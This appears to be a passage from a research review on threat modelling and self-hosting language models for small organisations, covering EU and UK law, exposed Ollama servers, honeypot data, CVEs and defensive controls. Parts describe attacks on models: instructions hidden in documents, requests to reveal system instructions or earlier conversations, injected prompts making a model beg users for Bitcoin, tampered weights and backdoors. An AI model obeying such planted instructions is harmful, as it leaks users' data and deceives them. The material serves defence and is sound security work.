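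Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested threat-modelling tools on two practice applications with 70 known security flaws between them. Their tool, ThreMoLIA, ran on GPT-5 and covered 65 of the flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE and no language model, covered 39. Ten of the flaws were in an AI customer-support feature. Microsoft's tool missed all ten and ThreMoLIA's best runs found them all, which is direct evidence that a conventional checklist can overlook the AI part of a system. On the larger application, single runs of ThreMoLIA found between 46 and 54 of the 63 flaws. Combining two runs, which a small team could do at almost no cost, raised the total to 58.

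Invented threats are harder to judge, because neither study deducted marks for them. Adamov and his co-authors relied on an automatic check to remove them. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents another drafting tool and acknowledges that its models can invent threats or attack steps, but its developers did not measure how often they do. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a small team, because every invented threat takes up attention that the short approach is supposed to save.

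Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful entry identifies the design flaw and a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and refers to the actual system. The rural body could prune its draft by deleting any entry that would apply equally well to a bank.

Shostack is sceptical about the whole practice. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, he doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon, and notes that trivial changes of wording can alter their answers a great deal. He worries even more about the readers. Chatbots sound confident, which is persuasive, and their output is tedious, so people stop reading closely. Judging a draft also takes some skill in threat modelling, which is what a small organisation lacks. Yet he concedes that a language model might still improve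 security when the alternative is untrained people or no threat model at all. (He discloses that he advises IriusRisk, a company that sells such tools.)

His doubts about accuracy may be out of date, because newer models have overtaken the ones in these tests. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they don't make an unskilled reader, such as an office manager, any better at spotting the mistakes that remain. Still, none of the 19 businesses in Getir's study had a threat model, so even a flawed draft would probably have helped them, provided that someone who knew the system read it and crossed out anything wrong. The draft would do harm if they filed it unread and took it as proof that they were safe.

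### Four extra questions

CIS accepts that its general controls need additions for language models. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* introduces a guide that extends them. The guide's advice includes treating every input as untrusted, controlling the documents used for retrieval, and keeping track of each model's origin and version. A small team that already has a baseline in place could reduce what it needs to four questions:

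1. **Who can write text that the model reads?** For the rural body, the answer includes seed companies and anyone who can edit a leaflet. For the law firm, it includes the other side in a dispute.
2. **What can the model read or do that the person using it cannot?** This brings up search indexes that ignore file permissions, and tools that send emails or change records. It also sets a limit on what a hidden instruction could achieve.
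3. **Where did the weights come from, and which version is running?** The team needs to know this to recognise a warning about its model and to go back to an earlier copy.
4. **If the model gave a harmful answer, who would notice before someone acted on it?** A lawyer can look up a precedent before citing it. A farmer with a sprayer may not check the dose.

Knowing where the weights came from will not reveal a backdoor, but a person who checks the answers may catch the effects of hidden behaviour that nobody found in the model. This is partly why the last question is included.

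An organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model needs a fifth question: what is in the training data, and who could have changed it? This covers data poisoning and attacks that extract private records from a model. Five questions are too few for the legal-model company, because its mistakes reach every customer.

The answers should fit on one page beside the data-flow diagram, and the team can review its threat model whenever one of them changes.

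## The case for leaving the risk with larger suppliers, and what the law leaves behind

Even a one-page threat model creates work, because someone has to install updates, read the logs and test each new release. A team that cannot do this work should arguably not run a model server. It could pay a larger company to run the model and spend its own time on what nobody else can look after, such as its documents and staff accounts.

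CISA, the American government's cyber security agency, makes this case for ordinary servers. Its *Cyber Guidance for Small Businesses* urges every business that keeps mail or file servers in its offices to move them to a cloud service. Such servers take skill to secure and time to patch and monitor, and the agency thinks few small businesses have enough of either.

Leaving the risk with larger suppliers also makes economic sense. An engineer at a hosting company who fixes a flaw protects thousands of customers at once, whereas small offices each have to make the same repair themselves.

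The argument applies only partly to language models. CISA wrote its advice, last updated in April 2024, about mail and files, and concedes that nobody can say categorically that the cloud is more secure. A mail server has to accept messages from strangers, but the law firm's model server can sit on the internal network and serve twelve people, so an unpatched flaw in it is harder to reach. The argument for a supplier is much stronger for the rural body, because its service is open to the public.

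### Three arrangements compared

An organisation can run an open-access model on its own hardware, pay a managed host to run one, or send requests to a provider's closed model through an API. CIS makes a similar distinction and describes the security obligations as "radically different". The table shows what happens to the main threats under each option.

| Threat | Own hardware | Open-access model on a managed host | Closed model through an API |
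|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in the inference server | Stays with the team | Moves to the host | Moves to the provider |
| Theft, fire or power cut stops the model | Stays | Moves to the host | Moves to the provider |
| Faulty or tampered weights | Stays | Partly moves: the team picks the model, but the host may supply the copy | Moves to the provider, and the team cannot inspect the weights |
| Attacker practises on an identical model | Stays | Stays | Largely disappears |
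| Outside company stores or discloses the text | Disappears | Arises | Arises |
| Leak to another customer of the same service | Disappears | Arises, unless the team pays for its own instance | Arises |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Search that ignores file permissions | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Wrong answer that someone acts on | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Stolen password or access key | Stays | Stays, and the thief can run up a bill | Stays, and the thief can run up a bill |
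| Model changes or is no longer available | Disappears | Mostly disappears: the team can take the same model to another host | Arises |

The supplier takes over mostly conventional server work, which is also the work a small team does worst. Threats that depend on the organisation's own documents and users remain under every arrangement. A hosted model is about as likely as a local one to follow an instruction hidden in a pest leaflet, unless the supplier has trained it better or screens its input.

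Staff can also cause leaks that no supplier could prevent. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial Intelligence for Small Business* describes how a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded people's names, contact details and health records to an AI system in early 2025. A lawyer in a hurry could do the same with a witness statement.

The managed host deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it takes over the patching but lets the team choose the model and decide how long to keep each version. Its main weakness is that other customers may share the system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and concluded that sharing a model between users exposes it to additional threats, especially unintended data leaks. A separate instance for each customer can be safer, but it costs more.

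An organisation that transfers a threat to a supplier also needs evidence that the supplier is dealing with it. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), recommends asking for a list of the software components, a documented patching schedule and independent assurance reports. The guidance is for public bodies, including small ones without AI specialists, so it would suit the rural body. A large provider probably has these documents ready, but a cheap hosting start-up may not.

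### Reasons to run the model in-house

Confidentiality is the strongest reason for an organisation to run its own model. *Privacy vs Power*, from the American software research company Galois, describes a project it did for a government contractor, in which much of the information was classified or controlled. The team had to consider that a host would have access to the text, and that many services train new models on their customers' prompts, which those models might later repeat. Business contracts often rule out training on prompts, but they don't necessarily rule out storing them.

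To keep its information confidential, the team in that project tried using local models to turn written descriptions of a system into a simple simulator. The models, which had up to 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), failed to follow parts of their instructions, wrote invalid code and could not read text in diagrams. Supervising them took at least as long as writing the code by hand, so the team built other tools instead. The tests date from 2025 and newer open-access models do better, but an organisation should still try a local model on its own work before buying hardware to run it.

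Galois also gives a rule of thumb that a model in a common compressed format needs roughly half to two-thirds of a gigabyte of memory per billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model therefore needs 15 to 20 gigabytes and fits on one good consumer graphics card. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 400 gigabytes, which requires at least five professional cards costing $10,000 or more each.

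Cost is a weaker reason to run a model in-house than many small organisations expect. If twelve lawyers each ask 30 questions a day, and each question, with its retrieved passages and answer, takes 6,000 tokens (the word pieces providers charge for), they will use about 475 million tokens over 220 working days. At $3 per million, within the range Galois gives for cloud models, that would cost about $1,400 a year. A $10,000 graphics card would take seven years to pay for itself, without counting electricity or the technician's time. A $2,000 card would take about 17 months, if a model small enough to fit on it were good enough for the work.

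Offline use matters mainly to the rural body. Its advisers could run a small model on a laptop at farms with no phone signal, where an API would not work.

Running the model in-house also protects a team from a supplier's changes. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* lists provider-driven model updates among the risks of language models. If an agronomist has checked 200 pesticide answers and the provider then replaces the model, those checks are no longer good evidence that the answers are right. A downloaded copy doesn't change, but it doesn't get repaired either, and NCSC-IE advises planning for when its developer abandons it or someone finds it compromised.

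### The law firm's duty of confidentiality

Paragraph 6.3 of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's codes of conduct requires solicitors in England and Wales to keep their clients' affairs confidential unless the law or the client permits disclosure. Under paragraph 2.3 of its code for firms, a firm remains accountable for work it carries out through contractors. A hosting contract can therefore give the firm a right to sue the supplier, but it does not transfer the firm's professional duty.

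The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, has published more specific guidance on what a firm takes on when it manages its own AI tool. The firm must harden the system, control access to it and separate it from the rest of the network. It must validate any open-weight model, because the regulator knows of people downloading malicious models from widely used sites. It also needs continuous monitoring, an incident plan, regular patches, and a way to delete data and logs and confirm they are gone. Before the tool goes live, the firm should test whether it can restore the system quickly.

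That list reads like an argument for using a supplier, though the regulator does not forbid self-hosting and allows an outside IT company to do the monitoring. The item on model weights hardly applies to the firm in the UK scenario. The Illinois ARDC treats the weights of a self-hosted model as highly sensitive, but this firm's would be so only if it had fine-tuned the model on case files.

The regulator suggests judging a tool separately for each class of information, which is probably the best way out of the dilemma. The firm could use a hosted model for published judgments and its standard contracts, and keep files from live disputes on a local model or away from language models altogether. Lawyers would then have to remember which tool is for which files. (How to protect the files technically is a separate problem from who hosts the model.)

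### The EU AI Act

The UK code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding and can apply to a British organisation that offers a model or an AI system in the EU. Uploading a model to a public hub where people in the EU can download it counts as offering it there.

The Act's main duties for models fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. This threshold is low, since that much computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set. A model above the threshold may still not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of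 tasks.

Most small organisations adapt a model that someone else trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count them as providers if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Fine-tuning by a small organisation falls far short of the one-third threshold. The computing power for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so for a given model the comparison depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold would then be 5 trillion tokens. If the law firm fine-tunes the model on 10,000 documents of 5,000 words each and goes through them three times, it uses about 200 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the threshold.

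If the firm cannot find out or estimate how much computing power it took to train the original model, the European Commission (2025) sets a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The firm's fine-tuning would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, still less than 1/3,000 of the lower threshold.

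An organisation can also become a model's provider without changing the model. Some developers exclude the EU when they release a model. If an organisation builds such a model into a system and offers that system in the EU, the European Commission considers the organisation to be the model's provider. The rural body should therefore read the licence before serving farmers on both sides of the Irish border.

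Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, although these are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

#### Changes in 2026

The EU amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the main changes, none of which alters the open-source exemption for models. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those systems include some used in the administration of justice, a category that covers tools for courts and similar bodies but not a law firm's own research.

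Organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the stricter duty was a burden on smaller enterprises in particular. Small firms can also provide simpler technical documentation and face lower penalties, although White & Case point out that many of the underlying requirements remain.

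The rural body gains least from the delays. If it offers its chatbot in the EU, it must tell farmers that they are dealing with an AI system. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the omnibus did not postpone this duty. A sentence at the top of the web page should be enough. A provider must also mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, and the extra time for systems already on the market ran out on 2 December 2026. A small body would find marking text much harder and would probably depend on whatever its host or inference server offers. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted final guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July.

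### Paid support and the open-source exemptions

The legal-model company hopes to live on support agreements, and both EU laws treat free software differently once someone makes money from it.

The AI Act's open-source exemption matters only if the company is the provider of a general-purpose model. It is almost certainly not a provider if it fine-tunes somebody else's model, but it probably is if it trains its own using more than 10²³ FLOP. The exemption would then remove the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities, to write documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if the company is outside the EU, to appoint a representative there. The company would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

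A provider can sell optional support without losing this exemption. The European Commission accepts paid support alongside a model that anyone can download and use freely, but counts it as monetisation if users have to buy it to get access, or if it is inseparable from the model or its security and the model would not work without it. Releasing essential security fixes only to paying customers would therefore be risky. The Commission does not count transactions between microenterprises as monetisation. EU law defines these as businesses with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

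The licence is more likely to cause trouble than the support. It must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for almost any purpose, though it may include proportionate safety restrictions. A licence that is free for small firms but paid for large ones does not meet this requirement. A licence that permits only legal work probably doesn't either, which is a problem because Sotiropoulos wants the company to restrict its model to legal work. The company could leave the licence open and train the model to decline other requests.

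#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Paid support is a bigger problem under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of the duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They include handling vulnerabilities and supplying security updates, generally for at least five years, which is a long commitment for a start-up.

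The Cyber Resilience Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it commercially. Under Recital 15, charging more than cost for technical support may be a sign of commercial activity. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* interprets the European Commission's draft guidance in the same way. Sorena, which sells compliance software, concludes from the March 2026 draft that optional support does not always make software commercial. The final guidance came out on 27 July 2026, and Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that its examples of commercial activity include paid enterprise editions and monetising services through the software.

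A company that depends on income from support agreements intends to make a profit from them, so it should plan on the regulation applying and get legal advice on the exact arrangement. It may still be able to argue that weights are not software, because the regulation defines software as computer code and weights are only numbers. But that argument would not help much, because a release normally includes code to load and run the model.

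If the company is a manufacturer under the regulation, it has had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency (*CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). Article 14 allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller report. Because these deadlines also apply during holidays, a small publisher needs an address where users can report attacks and at least two people who know how to file.

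The regulation also has a category with lighter duties, the open-source steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. Stewards must report only to the extent that they take part in development, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes them as using the platform "once applicable". The law firm supplies no software, so it is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. The rural body's free web page probably falls outside the regulation too.

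### UK data protection law

Data protection law applies to all three organisations whenever they handle personal data. The UK government notes in its code that this includes pseudonymised data, where another identifier replaces the name. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is the controller. A hosting company that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor. Under Article 28 of the UK GDPR, the controller must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and bind it by contract. The processor has duties of its own, but the firm that hires it remains the controller.

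Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for individuals. The assessment covers the processing, its necessity, the risks and the safeguards, so it can reuse much of a threat model. Large-scale use of health data or criminal records always requires one. Under Recital 91, an individual lawyer's client files do not count as large-scale, but a twelve-person firm falls somewhere between that lawyer and a large practice. A firm that plans to put years of medical and criminal cases into a searchable index would be wise to do the assessment anyway, wherever the model runs.

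Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must inform the controller "without undue delay", but this sets no fixed deadline, so the firm should write one into the contract. A firm that hosts the model itself will need access logs to establish which files an intruder opened, and it must keep those logs where the intruder cannot erase them.

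Most of the personal data the rural body holds is in its log of questions, which includes farmers' names and field locations. It can avoid most of the problem by not asking for names and by deleting old questions. The legal-model company has to act before release. If it trained on contracts that name real people, an impact assessment is its last good chance to find out whether the model repeats personal data from them.

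The EU's wider omnibus would amend the EU GDPR, but White & Case described those changes as still under negotiation after the AI part came into force. The amendments would not change the UK GDPR.

### Evidence that would settle the choice

Data on incident rates would settle more of this debate than further argument would. A useful study would follow organisations of similar size doing similar work, some running their own model server and some using a hosted model, and count the incidents and the harm in each group. CISA bases its advice on what it has seen repeatedly and gives no rates, and the UK breaches survey does not separate hosted models from self-hosted ones.

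Even with good data, the comparison could be misleading. A database can count a failure at a host as one incident even if it exposes thousands of customers, and an office without monitoring may never notice an intrusion. Organisations that host their own models probably also have more technical staff than those that don't, which would make self-hosting look safer than it would be for a typical small office.

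A team that has to choose now can ask who would install an urgent update while the technician is away. If the rural body has nobody, it should use a managed host, since most of its leaflets are public. A law firm that has nobody should keep its most sensitive files away from the model until it finds someone.

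## Which attacks reach small self-hosted models

The case for a short threat model depends on the assumption that attackers will use stolen passwords and unpatched software long before they try anything that works only on a language model. If that assumption is wrong, a small organisation needs the longer list of threats that a large provider uses. Researchers have tested it by scanning the internet for open model servers, running decoy servers, and recording which software flaws attackers exploit. Most of their evidence concerns Ollama, a free inference server that is popular because it is easy to install.

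### How many servers are open to the internet

Ollama has no built-in login, and its maintainers don't plan to add one, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026). Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the network, and to the whole internet if no firewall blocks it.

Cisco searched for such servers in 2025 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 1,000 in the first ten minutes. Its researchers then sent each server a trivial question. A correct answer meant that the server would run its model for anyone.

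Other counts are much higher, mainly because the methods differ. LeakIX ran its own scan, as did the internet-mapping company Censys for *Ollama Drama*. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched FOFA, an index similar to Shodan, for 15 kinds of AI software. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on *Silent Brothers*, which counted every server that appeared over 293 days.

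| Source | Type of count | Ollama servers | Response without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Shodan's index, 2025 | 1,139 | 214 answered the test question |
| Censys | Own scan of every port | 10,600 | 1,500 answered a test question |
| LeakIX | Own scan, February 2026 | 12,269 | All were open |
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA's index, April 2025 | 155,423 | More than 35% of sampled requests got a response |
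| SentinelLABS | Running total over 293 days | 175,108 | Not published |

The largest counts of open servers include many that were open only briefly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts just once, while about 23,000 stayed reachable and produced most of the activity. So the number open on any one day is probably in the low tens of thousands.

In tests by Cisco and Censys, fewer than one in five servers answered a question. Most of the others in Cisco's scan had no model installed, but a stranger could still have uploaded one.

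Nobody knows how many of these servers belong to small organisations. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts it studied to telecoms networks, including those of home internet providers, which suggests that hobbyists run many of them and small offices perhaps run some.

SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model output requests for actions such as reading a file or running code. This figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama reports tool calling as a feature of the model, and the program calling the model has to carry out the actions. The figure doesn't show how many servers had working tools connected to them.

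Hou and colleagues found other inference servers less often, counting 6,077 copies of vLLM, which is built for heavy use, and 4,234 of llama.cpp, which runs on modest hardware. Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, responded to fewer than 0.1% of requests made without a login. People who install software in a hurry tend to keep its default settings, so requiring a login by default makes a large difference.

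### What visitors do with an open server

A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users, so everyone who contacts it is either surveying the internet or looking for something to misuse. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built one that imitates Ollama without running a model. They put two copies in a commercial data centre and two on a university network, and left them open for 84 days from 29 June 2026.

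The four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 a day per copy. A typical visitor sent two or three requests to a copy, but one sent more than 60,000.

Nearly four-fifths of the requests were only checks on which version of Ollama was running or which models it had. Another 56,000 contained text for the model to process, and more than half of those were simple sums, which are an easy way to test whether a model works. Only 19 were for plainly dangerous material, such as a drug recipe.

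Many of the real attacks that Elzer and colleagues found were ordinary attacks on the computer. Intruders tried to read password files and cloud credentials, reach other services on the internal network, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

Other attacks were specific to language models. Visitors asked the model to repeat earlier conversations, reveal its instructions, and list secrets stored on the server. Some tried to create altered models under the names of well-known ones, and 27 requests contained instructions to make a model beg its users for Bitcoin.

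AI-specific attacks reach exposed servers, though the recorded ones were mostly crude. For a small team, the difference between these and conventional attacks matters less here than the debate suggests, because keeping strangers off the server stops both people mining cryptocurrency and people asking the model for old conversations.

Two other honeypot projects recorded similar activity. Elzer and colleagues report that HIVE-AI, which imitates five kinds of AI service, received 16,682 attack requests in 20 days. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) describes most of that activity as reconnaissance for later attacks.

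### Theft of model access

Someone who finds an open model server can use it as free computing, a practice often called LLMjacking. Finding one takes little skill because Ollama uses a standard port (a numbered channel for network traffic) and identifies itself to anyone who connects. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study, mentions public websites that list open Ollama servers.

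Someone who steals access to a self-hosted model can use it without paying and without a provider watching for abuse. SentinelLABS expects this to appeal most to people who need text in bulk for spam, phishing or disinformation.

Thieves may also resell stolen access. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 instructions telling the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, which are both more capable. They treat these as role-playing attacks, but the instructions would also make sense if somebody were selling access to those models and connecting buyers to a stranger's server instead. The honeypot data can't confirm this.

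The direct cost to the rural body may be small. If its machine draws 400 watts more when busy, a thief who used it day and night would add about £70 a month to the electricity bill, at 25p per kilowatt-hour. The body would probably care more that farmers' questions timed out while the thief was using the machine.

The bill can be much larger if the server also has access to a paid account. Ollama can pass requests to models in the cloud, and visitors to the honeypots named cloud models in about 9,600 prompts. If such a request succeeded, the provider would charge the organisation for it.

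SentinelLABS warns that criminals could route malicious traffic through a victim's connection, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household or office. Elzer and colleagues did not see anyone use their honeypots to attack third parties.

### Flaws in the server software

The most serious recent flaw in Ollama is CVE-2026-7482, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a software flaw.) Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, describes it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Anyone who could reach the server could make it send out parts of its memory, which might hold users' questions, the text of contracts they had asked about, the model's instructions, and keys to other services.

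An office where all staff share one server would be harmed most, because the server's memory could contain everyone's conversations. A law firm with no internet connection would still be exposed if an attacker had taken over one computer on its internal network.

Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists no exploitation as of 4 May. Borecraft, a small security site, dates the fix to 25 February, about ten weeks before Cyera published its advisory on 5 May. A technician who updated Ollama monthly would have had the fix well before hearing of the flaw.

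Cyera states that Ollama accepts connections from the whole network by default. SentinelLABS and the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) state that the default is to accept connections only from its own machine, though GCVE adds that many people use the open setting. Ready-made packages can change the default, so a team should check its own installation.

Visitors to the honeypots also tried to exploit other Ollama flaws. One, from 2024, lets an outsider learn which files are on the server. Another, CVE-2026-85180, lets an attacker make the server contact internal systems. The honeypots recorded attempts but could not show how often such attacks succeed on real servers.

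The other two inference servers have also had serious flaws. In vLLM, CVE-2025-62164 allowed a malformed request to crash the server and possibly run an attacker's code, until version 0.11.1 fixed it in November 2025. In llama.cpp, CVE-2025-49847 allowed a malicious model file to corrupt memory as it loaded. The developers fixed the flaw in June 2025.

#### AI products among all exploited flaws

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Only 28 were in AI systems of any kind. A third were in content management systems, the software behind ordinary websites, so the rural body's website may need attention before its model does.

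The clearest AI example in his data is Langflow, a tool for connecting models to documents and other software. Attackers broke into VulnCheck's decoy copies, collected passwords and keys (probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude), installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to move on to other machines. Apart from the entry point, the attacks resembled those on any other kind of server.

The number of recorded flaws has risen sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

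Exploitation has grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. Garrity puts newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of those published in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Flaws that researchers found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, at 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, rejects this kind of ratio. The number of records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so a falling percentage may not mean that anyone is safer. The number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10% over the previous six months. Although the low percentage is a good reason not to read 100,000 records, it does not justify postponing updates.

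When attackers do use a flaw, they can act quickly. Of the 332 exploited flaws covered in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attackers used 36% within a day of their publication and another 27% within a week.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes recent attacks, unrelated to AI, on OpenEMR, free software that medical practices can host themselves. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries after several of the software's flaws received CVE numbers on 8 November 2026, and the first attacks came the next day. The attackers stole database passwords and installed software that let them return. A small office that runs any server of its own also has to fix newly published flaws before attackers use them.

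### Controls and their cost in time

*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of devices at the edge of the internet, recommends keeping model servers on the local machine where possible and putting remote access behind a login or a private network. Cisco also recommends rate limits and regular checks for exposure. The times below are rough estimates for a technician who has done similar work. Someone new to it might need two or three times as long.

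| Control | How it works | What it stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on the local machine | The inference server accepts requests only from programs on the same computer | Strangers using the model directly or attacking the server's flaws | 10 minutes |
| Login in front of the server | A proxy, a program that receives requests first, asks for a password or key | Use by anyone without an account, including someone already on the office network | Half a day |
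| Private network (VPN) | Approved devices connect through an encrypted link, as if they were in the office | Exposure of the server when staff work from home | Half a day |
| Rate limits | The proxy caps how many requests each user can send and how long they can be | Free computing, overload and runaway bills | 2 hours |
| Automatic updates | The machine installs new versions on a schedule | Attacks on flaws that the developers have fixed | 1 hour, then 30 minutes a month to check |
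| Outside scan | Someone tries to reach the server from another internet connection | Forgotten settings and firewall mistakes | 15 minutes a month |

All six would take less than two working days to set up and under an hour a month to maintain, so most teams have time for them, though few will need every one. If the rural body runs its web page and its model on the same computer, the inference server can accept connections from that computer only. The law firm needs the login because its lawyers work on other computers, and it also needs the private network if they work from home.

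Besides checking passwords, the proxy can filter requests. Ollama accepts requests to install, copy and delete models in the same way as it accepts questions, but ordinary users only need to ask questions. A proxy that blocks everything else would stop outsiders from uploading altered models and from sending the requests behind Bleeding Llama. This probably gives the most protection for the least work of all the measures here.

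Cisco also suggests moving the server to an unusual port, but this does not replace a login. It will deter only the most basic scanners, since Censys found more than a quarter of its Ollama servers on non-standard ports.

Rate limits matter most for the rural body, whose web page has to accept questions from strangers. A cap such as ten questions a minute from each address would stop a script that floods the page, but not a slow one. The 60,000 requests that one visitor sent to a single honeypot would average about one every two minutes if spread evenly over 84 days. The page should also have a daily limit for each address, and another for all users together in case someone spreads requests over hundreds of addresses. Any paid account behind the page needs a spending cap.

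Large companies cannot install every update at once, so *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that they rank updates by whether attackers use the flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and what the business would lose. A team with four or five server programs can skip the ranking and install every update.

Automatic updates carry some risk. An update can break the service, so the technician should keep the previous version. Borecraft also reported in May 2026 that flaws in Ollama's Windows updater were still unpatched. Even so, automatic updates are usually safer for a team with nobody to install them by hand.

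The outside scan needs no special software. The technician can turn off a phone's Wi-Fi and try to open the server's address and port over the mobile network. If the server replies without asking for a login, anyone on the internet can reach it too. Looking up the office's address on Shodan takes another minute and shows which services are visible from outside.

Like Cyber Essentials, these controls do nothing about an instruction hidden in a document.

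### What scans and honeypots miss

Scans count open servers but don't show how many have been exploited. The counts may also include decoys, since the four honeypots that Elzer and colleagues ran would look like servers left open by mistake.

Scans also miss every server that can't be reached from the internet, so these counts would not include the law firm's model, which runs on an internal network. An attacker would have to reach it through a stolen laptop, a deceptive email or a document from the other side in a dispute, and the figures above contain almost no information about those routes.

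Honeypots have a different gap in coverage. Elzer and colleagues recorded no instructions hidden in documents, but their decoys had no document store and no staff to give them emails. Their design also ruled out attacks on training data. Their results are therefore weak evidence that either kind of attack is rare.

VulnCheck's catalogue has the same limitation for a different reason. It lists software flaws, but a hidden instruction often works on software that has no bug, so such an attack may never receive a CVE number.

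Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. A cryptocurrency miner slows the machine down and runs the fans at full speed. If a hidden instruction makes the model leak a client's position, the log may show only a routine request for a summary. Any count of detected incidents will therefore overstate the share of ordinary attacks such as mining.

The evidence is good enough for a small team to decide what to do first. Bots find exposed servers, and cheap, conventional controls stop most of what they try. The evidence doesn't show how much more work the law firm should do to protect its documents.

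A better honeypot would help show which attacks reach small self-hosted models. Researchers could set up an imitation law firm with invented case files, a working search tool and an email address that accepts documents from strangers, and run it for a year. Each file would contain a unique web address that alerts the researchers when anyone opens it. They could then compare how many files leaked through stolen passwords or unpatched software and how many through the model's answers.

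Insurers and regulators could collect the same information from real incidents by asking how the attacker got in and whether a language model handled the data. The UK breaches survey could ask businesses whether they run a model themselves, which would provide the missing estimate of how many do, needed to calculate how often they have such incidents.

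## Whether a small team can check a model it did not train

A downloaded model can be harmful even if strangers can't reach the server. Its files can contain malicious code that runs when the model loads, but a small team can avoid nearly all such code by refusing the file format that allows it. Someone can also alter a model after its developer publishes it. The team can detect most tampering if the developer has published something to compare the download with. It has little chance of finding a backdoor that the model learned in training, which would be in the weights.

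### Code hidden in model files

For years, developers usually shared models as pickle files, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include calls to almost any Python function. Loading the file runs the instructions, so an attacker can add one that connects the computer to the attacker's own machine before anybody has asked the model a question. Names ending in .pkl, .pt, .pth or .bin often indicate a pickle file.

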